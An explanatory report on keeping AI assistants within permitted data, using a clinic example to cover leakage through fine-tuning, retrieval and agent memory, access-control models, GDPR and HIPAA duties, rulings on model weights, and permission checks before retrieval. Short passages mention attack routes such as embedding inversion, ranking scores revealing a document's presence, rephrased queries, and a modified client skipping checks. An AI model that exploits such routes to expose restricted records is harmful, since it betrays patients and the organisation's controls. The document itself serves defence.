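# Data discernment in AI systems: controlling which data a model may use for whom and for what purpose

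## What the problem is and the ideas needed to follow it

Data discernment in an AI system means using only the data permitted for a given user and purpose. The term is informal. Researchers work on the problem under other names, including access control, permission-aware retrieval (searching only the documents a user may read) and contextual integrity (a theory of privacy explained below). *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) proposed another name, "sensitivity awareness", for a language model's ability to respect access restrictions when it answers employees. The problem arises because organisations now give a single assistant, built on a large language model, access to data that different people have different rights to see.

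Suppose a clinic's file on one patient holds a diagnosis, a billing code for the last visit, and a mental-health note in which the doctor recorded what the patient said in therapy. Four staff members ask the same assistant about this patient, and the clinic's rules entitle each of them to a different part of the file.

| Who asks | Purpose | Diagnosis | Billing code | Mental-health note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
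| Doctor | Treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Treatment | Yes | No | No |
| Billing clerk | Payment | No | Yes | No |
| Researcher | Research | Yes, without the patient's name | No | No |

These rules are invented and simpler than real ones (a real insurance claim usually includes a diagnosis too), but the special handling of the note has a real precedent. The privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health law, treats almost all health information alike but gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separate from the main record, as Psychiatric News' *Remember to Keep Psychotherapy Notes Separate From Patient’s Medical Record* (2016) explains. The regulators' reasoning, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, is that these notes contain sensitive details useful only to the treating provider. Diagnoses, medications and other information needed for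 treatment or payment go in the main record.

Which data may be used depends on the purpose as well as the person. If the doctor opens the same file for a study, the researcher's row of the table applies, so the name and the note are withheld. In privacy law, the underlying principle is called purpose limitation.

### How a database decides, and what a model lacks

A database handles a request in two steps. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation decides what that person may read. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the two.

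*Row Security Policies*, a page in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, describes the second step in detail. Once an administrator turns on row security, the database evaluates a yes-or-no expression for each row before applying any condition from the user's query, except that functions guaranteed not to leak information may run first. It does not process rows that fail this check. If the table has no policy, it returns no rows. Administrators can also grant access to individual columns. In the manual's example, an ordinary user who requests a whole table of accounts gets an error, but can list every column except the one holding password hashes. In the clinic, the nurse's login would have access to the diagnosis column but not the note, so the database would not use the note's text in any query the nurse runs.

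Superusers bypass the check, and so, normally, does the table's owner, so an assistant logged in under an administrator's account would get every row no matter who was typing. If the policy looks up a user's clearance in a second table, a query already running when an administrator lowers that clearance can also return newly restricted text. But an engineer knows where to look for such faults, because the rule is in one place and acts on one row at a time.

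A language model does not store a patient's record in a row that an access rule can check. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts text better, and each passage slightly shifts a great many of them. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a model's knowledge as entangled and spread across the whole network. They consider it nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from general ability without damaging the model. But when they gave three open models the same queries under different permission classes, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an answer) fell into distinguishable clusters. The stated permission therefore has a detectable effect on the computation, even though the stored knowledge stays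 mixed.

*Why data governance is essential for enterprise AI* dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. At that time, Keyser wrote, companies had well-established tools for controlling who could read a database but no dependable way to vary a model's output by the user's role.

### Three routes into an answer

Protected data can reach an answer through training, through retrieval, or through what an agent reads and remembers while it works.

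Organisations usually fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from nothing. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on general text and continues its training on a smaller set of the organisation's own documents. *Position*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), gives the example of Bob, an employee who works outside human resources and cannot open its files on pay policy. If the company fine-tunes a model on those files and gives Bob access to it, he can obtain the policies through his questions, on purpose or by accident. Bhatt and colleagues write that fine-tuning on several departments' data without access rules "flattens internal data silos". Part of the danger is memorisation, in which a model retains training text closely enough to reproduce it, but they stress that a model can also disclose the substance of a restricted document in paraphrase. Jayaraman,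 Marathe and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Permissioned LLMs* that an organisation's access controls "can completely break down" when one fine-tuned model serves people with different access privileges.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies a model with documents at the time of a question, without changing the model's weights. A program usually finds these documents in a store by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, computed so that texts with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. The program embeds every passage in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and gives the model the question along with the nearest passages as context. Nearness measures only similarity of subject, so if the billing clerk asks why the patient's last visit ran to an hour, the nearest passage may well be the mental-health note.

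Data can leak through more than the passages themselves. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in systems of this kind, points out that an attacker can invert embeddings to recover text, and that the scores used to rank passages reveal whether a particular document is in the store. In a clinic, the presence of a patient's therapy file suggests to an outsider that the patient has been in therapy.

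An agent is a model that takes several steps with tools to finish a task. It reasons about the goal, chooses an action such as a database query or a message, observes the result, and repeats until the task is done. Many agents also write to a memory that lasts between sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that privacy checks used to work only at the final answer, and that with agents they no longer work there. Sensitive text now passes through generated queries, retrieved rows, tool inputs and the agent's working notes before anyone sees a reply. Information stored in one session can appear in another, for a different user. Agents also often have broader permissions than any single task needs.

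Shared memory is hard to control because restricted information stored in it may not look like a restricted record. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) is concerned with results that an agent computed legitimately for one person but that another person had no right to derive. Suppose the doctor asks the clinic's agent which patients are at risk of missing their next appointment, and the agent uses the mental-health notes to make a list, which it saves. A week later the billing clerk asks which accounts may need chasing, and the agent uses the list in its memory to answer. That answer depends on the mental-health notes, even though the clerk never read them.

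Researchers have not studied these routes equally. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks through agents or with two kinds of snooping (inferring personal facts from innocuous data and gathering scattered public ones). The review stops in 2025, and agents have since drawn much more research, but the imbalance explains why the evidence on training is older and deeper than the evidence on agents.

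### Rules for who may read what

All the proposals for controlling these routes borrow from a few established kinds of rule. The oldest is the access control list (ACL), which lists the people or roles allowed to read a given document. ACLs are easy to understand but tedious to maintain, because the owner has to decide on each person in advance and each entry stays until somebody removes it. As Hu and colleagues note, people who change jobs therefore tend to accumulate privileges.

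Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job and assigns people to jobs. The clinic would define "nurse" once, and every nurse would get the same rights. Roles multiply when a decision depends on several conditions together. If only nurses on the premises with recent privacy training may open records, the clinic needs a separate role for that combination and another for each new combination. Hu and colleagues call this growth "role explosion".

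Attribute-based access control avoids this by testing properties of the user, the data and the circumstances when each request is made. In the NIST guide's example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department gets access on arrival, with no change to the rule or the records. The two older methods are in some ways special cases of this one, because each tests a single attribute, which is identity for an ACL and role for role-based access control.

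A patient may want the family doctor to read their record, but not every doctor in the building. Relationship-based access control grants access by the user's tie to the person or object concerned. Rizvi, Fong and colleagues (2015), in *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS*, added it to a medical records system used in many countries. The system's developers had complained that they could restrict what users did but could not let a user see patient X and not patient Y. The added check uses a graph G, in which labelled arrows such as "patient-of" connect people. A request (v, r), in which person v asks for resource r, passes the relationship check when RP(G, u, v) = 1, where u is the owner of r and RP tests for the required relationship. For the family-doctor rule, RP gives 1 when a "patient-of" arrow runs from patient u to doctor v. The existing role check still runs first, and a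 user must pass both.

OpenFGA, a software project for permissions of this type, publishes a sample healthcare model similar to the example here. Providers and nurses assigned to a patient's care team can view the patient's record, and a separate permission covers sensitive fields. Diagnoses inherit their visibility from the patient and visit they belong to instead of having their own access lists.

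Any of these schemes can include purpose as one more condition. Purpose-based access control, which Lahjouji and Colaco list beside the role and attribute models, compares the purpose of a request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. The purpose of a request is hard to find out because a login, though good evidence of who somebody is, is very poor evidence of why they are asking.

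### Contextual integrity

Access rules state who may read what, but they do not explain why the clerk should have the billing code and not the note. To explain that, researchers mostly use contextual integrity, a theory by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, and a full description of a flow takes five parameters. Here they are for a request in which the billing clerk asks the assistant for the code of the patient's last visit.

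| Parameter | Meaning | The clerk's request |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person the information is about | The patient |
| Sender | Whoever passes the information on | The clinic, through its assistant |
| Recipient | Whoever receives it | The billing clerk |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | A billing code |
| Transmission principle | The condition on which it passes | In confidence, as far as the insurance claim requires |

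Changing one entry can change the verdict. If the recipient were the patient's employer, or the mental-health note replaced the code, the flow would break a norm that most people would recognise. *Privacy in Context*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, allows for a third outcome besides conformance and breach, a lacuna, where no norm covers the flow. AI systems are likely to produce many lacunae. Clinics have long-standing norms about what a doctor may tell a nurse, but probably none about what an assistant may carry over from the doctor's conversation into the nurse's.

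The five parameters do not include purpose. If a clerk looks up a neighbour's billing code out of curiosity, the request matches the first four rows of the table, and only the wording of the fifth rules it out. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, because US health and financial privacy rules refer to use so often. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded", partly because one company can acquire another's data by buying the company, even where the rules would have restricted a transfer between the two.

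### Five views and four questions

The main disagreement is over where in the system the decision should happen. Five views compete:

- Check permissions before retrieval: a gate, meaning a program outside the model, permits or denies each document by fixed rules before the model receives any of it, which is the position of Bhatt and colleagues.
- Keep the permissions in a knowledge graph, a store of facts as entities joined by named relations, so that the system can work out access from those relations; GitLab's *Security Architecture* describes a first version that limits users to groups where they hold at least a set role.
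- Build permissions into the model, for instance with adapters, small sets of added weights that each come from one data set and that the system switches on only for people entitled to that data.
- Teach the model what to withhold, so that it judges from the user, the request and the content whether a disclosure is proper.
- Attach labels that follow data after it is read, an approach called information-flow control, which Lahjouji and Colaco recommend to any builder who can adopt only one advanced mechanism.

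One dispute is about whether anyone can withhold or remove data that a model has already learned. If this is possible, an organisation could train on everything and restrict access later. Otherwise, it has to decide who will use a model before training it. A second dispute is about whether a model can decide who should see what. Bhatt and colleagues reject any defence that works only with some probability, while supporters of training models to make this judgement reply that fixed rules cannot account for meaning or circumstance.

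The other two questions remain even if the gate works perfectly. One is whether an organisation's existing permissions are correct. A gate enforces permissions even when they are wrong, and oversharing (permissions that let people read more than anyone intended) is common. The other is whether blocking a document protects the facts in it. The clinic's clerk isn't allowed to read the mental-health note, but if the billing code stands for an hour of psychotherapy, the clerk already knows that the patient is seeing a therapist.

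## What privacy law and duties of confidence require

Real law would determine much of the clinic's fictional table of who may see what. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers most handling of personal data by organisations. HIPAA's privacy rule covers health information held by US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Under both, whether staff may have information depends on what they need it for.

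### Purpose in the GDPR

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not then use it in a way incompatible with them. The same article requires data minimisation, which limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes. An organisation can't judge what is necessary until it has fixed the purpose, so a clinic can't defend an assistant that reads whole files on the ground that the extra material might be useful. The clinic must also be able to show that it complies.

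The lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Principles Relating to Processing* that an organization must choose its purpose by the time it starts processing data, and that general labels such as "advertising" or "IT security" are too vague to count. "Artificial intelligence" would presumably be too vague as well.

Organisations often want to reuse data they already hold. Suppose the clinic wants to fine-tune its assistant on ten years of consultation notes, which it collected in order to treat people. Unless the patients consent or a suitable law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) requires the clinic to ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering at least these factors:

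- any link between the two purposes;
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the organisation and the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it is health data or another sensitive kind;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifying details with codes that only the holder of separate information can trace back).

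An assistant that helps the same doctors treat the same patients is fairly closely linked to the original purpose, while a model that the clinic sells to an insurer has almost no link to it. In both cases, the patients spoke in confidence about their health, which counts against reuse, and the consequences could be serious if the model repeats their words to the wrong person. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* describes the provision as a compatibility test and not an independent ground for processing, so passing the test does not by itself justify the reuse.

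Article 5 is more lenient about research. It treats further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. Purpose limitation therefore does not prevent the clinic's researcher from using the data. The researcher doesn't get the patient's name, though, because Article 89 requires researchers to work without identifying people wherever the study allows it.

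Article 9 adds a second requirement for health data, which may not be processed unless an exception applies. Most of the exceptions are defined by purpose. One covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, provided the people handling the data, or the professional responsible for them, are under a duty of secrecy. Another covers research based on EU or national law with specific protections for the people concerned. Explicit consent also permits processing in most cases, and member states may add their own conditions.

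Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when the organisation no longer needs it for its purpose or processed it unlawfully. But clinics usually have a legal duty to keep treatment records for years, so a patient often cannot have the original note deleted. That duty would be a weak justification for keeping a second copy inside a fine-tuned model. The second copy would be hard to erase because, as Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, the model holds no discrete record to delete, and user data may also remain in embeddings and caches.

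Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, comes closest to requiring data discernment. An organisation must build appropriate safeguards into a system when it chooses how to process data, and keep them working afterwards. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits both how much data the organisation collects and who can access it. The article doesn't prescribe a technology. It requires measures appropriate to the risk, the cost and the state of the art, which leaves room for all five views on where the decision belongs. Pasting the statute into the assistant's instructions would be a weak measure, though. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU legislation made a negligible difference to how often the model acted lawfully.

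### The minimum-necessary rule in HIPAA

The US rule is closer to a technical specification. The US health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, directs a provider to take reasonable steps to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose. For internal use, the provider's written policies must identify which people or classes of people need access to do their jobs, which categories of information they need, and on what conditions. This nearly describes role-based access control. The provider does not have to review each internal use. If a role needs the entire medical record, the policy must state this explicitly and justify it.

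The best-known exception to HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule covers disclosures to another provider for treatment and that provider's requests for information. HHS states that the exception does not cover uses of information for treatment within an organisation, so the common shorthand "treatment is exempt" is only half right. When a clinic's doctor asks the clinic's own assistant about a patient, that is a use, and the rule applies. The practical effect is modest because the clinic may adopt a policy that opens whole records to treating staff, but it must have that policy.

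The rule, as Bricker Graydon reproduces it, binds a "business associate" as well as the provider, so a software company that runs the assistant on patient records for the clinic will normally have the same duty.

Section 164.508 of the federal regulations requires the patient's written authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes kept apart from the main record, including treatment by anyone except the professional who wrote them. If the clinic files its mental-health note in the main chart, the note loses this protection and becomes ordinary health information, which a retrieval program would index with the rest of the chart.

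### The clinic's four staff under both laws

Assume that the clinic stores the note separately and that the doctor in the example is the therapist who wrote it.

| Request | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, for treatment | The healthcare exception applies, because the doctor has a duty of secrecy | Clinic policy may open the whole record; the author of the note may use it |
| Nurse, for treatment | Same exception, limited to what the nurse's work requires | Clinic policy decides; the note needs the patient's authorisation |
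| Billing clerk, for payment | The exception can cover administration if the clerk is also under a duty of secrecy; only what the bill requires | Minimum necessary for payment; the note needs authorisation |
| Researcher, for research | Compatible purpose, but needs the research exception or explicit consent, and no identities where the study can do without them | Authorisation, a review board's waiver, or data stripped of identifiers; a waiver does not open the note |

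The invented rules are fairly sound but have one gap, because removing the patient's name does not make a record anonymous under HIPAA. The usual method requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including record numbers and exact treatment dates. An assistant that removed the name but gave the researcher the date of the visit would not meet this requirement.

The two laws also deny the nurse access in different ways. HIPAA has a fixed rule about psychotherapy notes, which a gate can enforce once someone has labelled the document. The GDPR has no separate category for these notes. It treats a therapist's note as health data, like the diagnosis, and whether the nurse may read it depends on whether the nurse needs it. Somebody has to make that judgement, either in advance for all nurses or at the time for this one.

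### One person, two purposes

A doctor's right to use a patient's note can depend on the purpose. The healthcare exception covers a doctor's request to open the note to prepare for a therapy session, but not the same doctor's request to open the same note to look for cases for a study. Under HIPAA, the doctor would need the patient's authorisation to use the note for research.

An access control list cannot express this dependence on purpose. It is a function A(u, d) that returns 1 if user u may read document d and 0 otherwise, whereas the law requires a function L(u, d, p) that also takes the purpose p. Here L(doctor, note, treatment) = 1 and L(doctor, note, research) = 0, but A(doctor, note) has a single value. If that value is 1, the doctor can also use the note for research, and if it is 0, the doctor cannot read it for treatment. Roles have the same problem if the doctor has only one.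 The clinic could give the doctor two roles or make purpose a condition of access, and researchers have built databases that check a declared purpose on each query.

All of these depend on the doctor declaring the purpose honestly, and the law allows such reliance to a degree. Under the HHS guidance, an organisation deciding what to disclose may rely on a professional on its own staff who states that the request is the minimum necessary for a stated purpose, or on a researcher's documents from a review board, if that reliance is reasonable in the circumstances. Relying on a purpose that the doctor selects from a menu and the clinic logs for later audit could well meet that standard. It is much harder to defend relying on a purpose that the assistant guesses from the wording of the question, because no one has vouched for it.

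### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR applies to personal data that an assistant reads and writes, but it is less clear whether it also applies to the model itself, the file of weights that remains after training. If the weights contain personal data, then even storing the model is processing, a patient can demand erasure of their data from it, and giving a copy to another company is a disclosure of patient records. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the training and the answers but not to the stored weights.

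Hamburg's data protection authority took the second position in a July 2024 discussion paper on large language models and personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, fragments often shorter than a word, and stores numerical relations among them. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and a candidate's exam answers as personal data because they can be tied to a particular person, but the regulator argued that a token or a weight has no such tie. It knew that attackers can sometimes extract training text, but thought that the effort might well be disproportionate and that an output matching the training data does not prove that the model stored it. On this view, people can request access to or erasure of personal data in a system's inputs and outputs but not in the model, and a company that deploys a model does not act unlawfully merely because the developer trained it unlawfully.

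The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator. It said that nobody may assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from it, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators make it case by case, relying heavily on the developer's documentation. The Board was also stricter than Hamburg on unlawful training. It expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check appropriately how that developer obtained the data, and it disregards the unlawful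 training only if the resulting model is anonymous.

The main question is whether to judge a model by how it holds information or by what people can get out of it. A compressed or encrypted file doesn't look like a patient record, but it contains one if the right program can restore it. The same reasoning could apply to a model, even though Hamburg is surely right that no weight corresponds to a patient. The Board's test is also practical, because engineers can run it. France's regulator, the CNIL, took the same approach in guidance of July 2025 and advised developers to attack their own models to see whether personal data comes out.

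Two court rulings have since shifted the argument, though neither was about whether a language model is personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, a banking authority, over comments that the Board had passed to a consultancy under code numbers. The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who has it, and that this depends largely on whether the holder can identify the person. Applied to models, this reasoning would suggest that the same weights could be personal data at the clinic, where staff would recognise a patient from a few details, but not at a company that cannot identify the patient.

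The other ruling, from a Munich regional court in November 2025, is a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced largely intact in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters and that this counted as a copy under copyright law, even though the parameters are only numbers that yield probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for an image generator. It held that weights which do not store the pictures are not an infringing copy of them.

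The Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's theory, because it treats information dispersed over the weights as present in the model once anybody can easily retrieve it. It doesn't settle the privacy question, because copyright law is concerned with whether a work has been copied, while the GDPR covers information that relates to an identifiable person. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, and famous lyrics appear many times on the web, while a therapist's note may appear only once in the training data. Still, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on patient files and lets staff question it would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg paper, because its employees are the people best placed to recognise whom the output describes.

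### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators may change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. As White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The member states resisted this change, as did the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor in a joint opinion.

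The EU member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis of the text, it adds an Article 25a under which pseudonymised data is not personal data for a third party who cannot identify the person. If that party passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. This is close to the Court of Justice's reasoning in 2025.

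A new Article 88bis would allow organisations to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", a ground that needs no consent but requires them to weigh their interest against that of the people affected. Developers already rely on this ground, and a court in Cologne accepted it in May 2025 when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. As late as April 2026, the member states opposed writing it into the law, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

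The exception for health data is narrower but more relevant here. It covers only health data that is in the training data incidentally, without anyone having set out to collect it. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. The exception would not help a clinic that deliberately trains on patient records, but it would let general developers lawfully withhold health data they cannot remove. It would therefore matter legally whether anyone can reliably withhold what a model has learned.

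The privacy group noyb objects that the safeguards are empty. Its *AI* (2026) calls the Council text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and points out that the rights and duties listed in Article 88bis would apply even if the article did not mention them. That is a fair point about the drafting, but it also means that the article leaves those existing duties in place.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against the Council's position and that Parliament expected to settle its own in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its negotiations after its largest group, the EPP, split. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 rules and the Board's opinion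 stand.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models because of how they obtained the data, which has let it avoid the question of what a model contains. It first did so in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, to delete the models and algorithms it had built with them. A 2022 settlement required the same of WW, formerly Weight Watchers, because its diet app had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

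In 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had let every employee and hundreds of contractors watch any customer's videos, whether or not their jobs required it, and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. The settlement required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

These orders require a model to be deleted because it was built from the data, even if no one could extract a single record from it. Most of them are settlements, so courts have had few chances to test how far the power extends. In Europe, the Board's opinion also allows regulators to order a model's erasure if they can justify it as proportionate. The risk is greatest for an organisation that trains one model on all its data, since one department's unlawfully obtained files could force it to delete the whole model. Keeping each data set in a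 separate adapter would limit the loss.

### Contracts, trade secrets and professional secrecy

Much of the information an organisation has to withhold is not personal data. A confidentiality agreement typically allows the recipient to use information for only one named purpose, such as evaluating a merger, so the recipient has to limit use by purpose, as the GDPR requires for personal data. US and EU law protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company could lose that protection if it lets its AI assistant repeat a secret formula to any employee or visitor who asks.

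Doctors and lawyers have personal duties too. In Germany, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority commits a crime under section 203 of the Criminal Code. Since 2017 the section has let professionals share secrets with outside service providers, but only as far as the provider's work requires. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter the client's confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. The association's reason was that the tool could give a lawyer working for one client information that another client told a colleague in confidence, which could happen even if the tool is used only within the firm.

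## The case for checking permissions before retrieval

The most direct way to meet these duties is to keep protected data out of the model. The clinic leaves its records in a store, trains no model on them, and checks the user's permissions before retrieving any. The model then writes its answer using only records that the user is already allowed to read.

### Why keep the data out of the weights

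Supporters of this view want ordinary software to make access decisions, because it returns the same result every time it gets the same request and an engineer can test the rule in advance. A model offers no such assurance. Suppose the staff of a large hospital ask 10,000 questions a day that involve restricted records. A model that withholds correctly 99.9% of the time will still disclose something it shouldn't about ten times a day, and anyone who is refused can rephrase the question and try again. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft reject outright defences that rely on the model to withhold data. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post, likewise argues that AI "is not—and should not be—your policy engine". It still allows AI to be used in drafting and reviewing access policies, as long as people remain responsible for the intent behind them.

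Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, build this distrust into the design of a system for companies that share one assistant. They assume that the model may leak anything in its context, so they check permissions before assembling the context. Because the model holds no customer's data, all the customers can share it, which saves the operator the cost of running a separate copy for each. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that the check doesn't protect data the model absorbed in training. If a clinic has already fine-tuned its assistant on therapy notes, adding the check afterwards won't protect those notes.

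An influential version of the idea was a response to copyright risk. In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Min, Gururangan and colleagues trained a model on 228 billion tokens of text, all of it in the public domain or under permissive licences. They put legally riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate datastore that the model uses only when answering. If an author objects, the operator can delete the book from the datastore without retraining the model.

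On kinds of text unlike its training data, SILO's model, which had not learned from the riskier text, did worse than a model trained on a broader and mostly riskier collection, but the datastore closed about 90% of the gap. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the tests, which compared how well the model predicted a Harry Potter book with and without the other books of the series in the datastore. This test measures how useful the datastore is, not whether protected text appears in answers. SILO's datastore was also the same for every user. A permission gate extends the idea by, in effect, removing a document from the datastore for one user at a time.

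### From login to answer

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program embeds each document's passages and stores with each passage a list of the people and groups who may read the document. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes this step for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system, where the program copies each document's permissions into fields of the search index. It records people and groups by ID numbers from the organisation's login directory, which stay the same when somebody's name or email address changes. The program can read only the SharePoint sites that an administrator has selected for it, which limits what a fault could expose.

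When the billing clerk asks why the patient's last visit ran to an hour, the system takes five steps:

1. **Authenticate.** The clinic's login service identifies the clerk and supplies the clerk's job and groups, along with a declared purpose if the clinic asks for one. The gate never takes these from the chat, where anybody can type that they are a doctor.
2. **Search.** The program looks for the passages nearest to the question, ideally only among those whose permission field matches the clerk.
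3. **Check.** The gate puts each candidate to the clinic's permissions service and drops any that fail.
4. **Fetch.** The program reads the text of the remaining passages from the store.
5. **Assemble.** It gives the model the question, those passages and any earlier conversation that the clerk may still see.

The mental-health note may be the best match for the question, but its permission field lists only the doctor who wrote it, so the second step excludes it. The model receives the billing code and the appointment time and has to answer from those.

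Arceo and Narsing write the condition as a formula. For a question q from user u, the system may return a document d from the collection D only if it belongs to the set

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where θ is a cut-off for relevance and P is the access policy. An ordinary search program tests only the first half. To respect purpose limitation, P would also have to take the purpose as an input, like the legal rule L(u, d, p).

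The permission check has to run on a server that the user does not control. If an app on the user's computer coordinates the search, a modified copy of the app can call a search that doesn't check permissions. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks whether the app or the server coordinated the search, as long as the app worked as intended, but only the server version protects the data when it doesn't. Their server version took about three seconds longer per answer.

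The gate also needs a rule for documents with no permission label. Liu and colleagues tested both allowing and blocking unlabelled documents on a small collection. When the gate allowed them, it let through 12.5% of the documents it should have blocked. Blocking them reduced that to zero and lowered scores on ordinary questions by roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for a clinic. Neither rule helps if a document has the wrong label. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), the gate decided all 2,520 test cases correctly, so every error came from labels that models had written.

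*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, questions whether an identity check before retrieval is enough. Access rules do little to control what a model writes once text is in its context, so the review recommends supervision from the query through to the answer. The check can be enough for confidentiality between colleagues, because the user may read every passage the model draws on. It isn't enough when someone may read a text but not reproduce it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a subscriber to a licensed database who may look things up but may not copy out whole chapters.

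### Filtering before or after the search

There are four common ways to combine the permission check with the search.

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | The search ranks only passages that the user may read | The index has to support filtered search |
| Post-filtering | The search ranks everything, and the program discards what the user may not read | Few results may survive, or none |
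| Separate indexes | Each group has its own index, and the program searches only those open to the user | Documents that several groups share need copies or repeated searches |
| Row-level security | The database that holds the passages applies its own access rule to each row | One database has to handle both permissions and similarity search |

Post-filtering is the easiest method to add to an existing system. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes the steps: the search returns candidates, the program checks whether the user can view each one, and only the permitted ones go to the model. Because the check comes before the model receives any text, post-filtering keeps restricted text from the model as well as pre-filtering does, but the two methods differ in how much useful text they leave.

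Suppose a user may read a share p of all documents, and permission is independent of relevance. If the search returns k candidates and the system then filters them by permission, an average of kp remain, and the chance that none remain is (1 − p)^k. If the user may read 5% of documents, a top ten keeps 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 documents on average, and the chance of an empty result is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The assistant would then tell the user it had found nothing, although thousands of permitted documents might answer the question.

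The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than needed. If 5% of candidates pass the permission check, the program has to fetch 200 to keep ten on average, and a little over 300 to have a 95% chance of keeping at least ten.

In practice, permission and relevance are rarely independent, which can help or hurt. A nurse mostly asks about patients on their own ward, whose records they may already see, so the filter will keep far more than 5% of the candidates. But the clerk's question about the long visit mainly matches therapy notes, and the filter may remove all of them.

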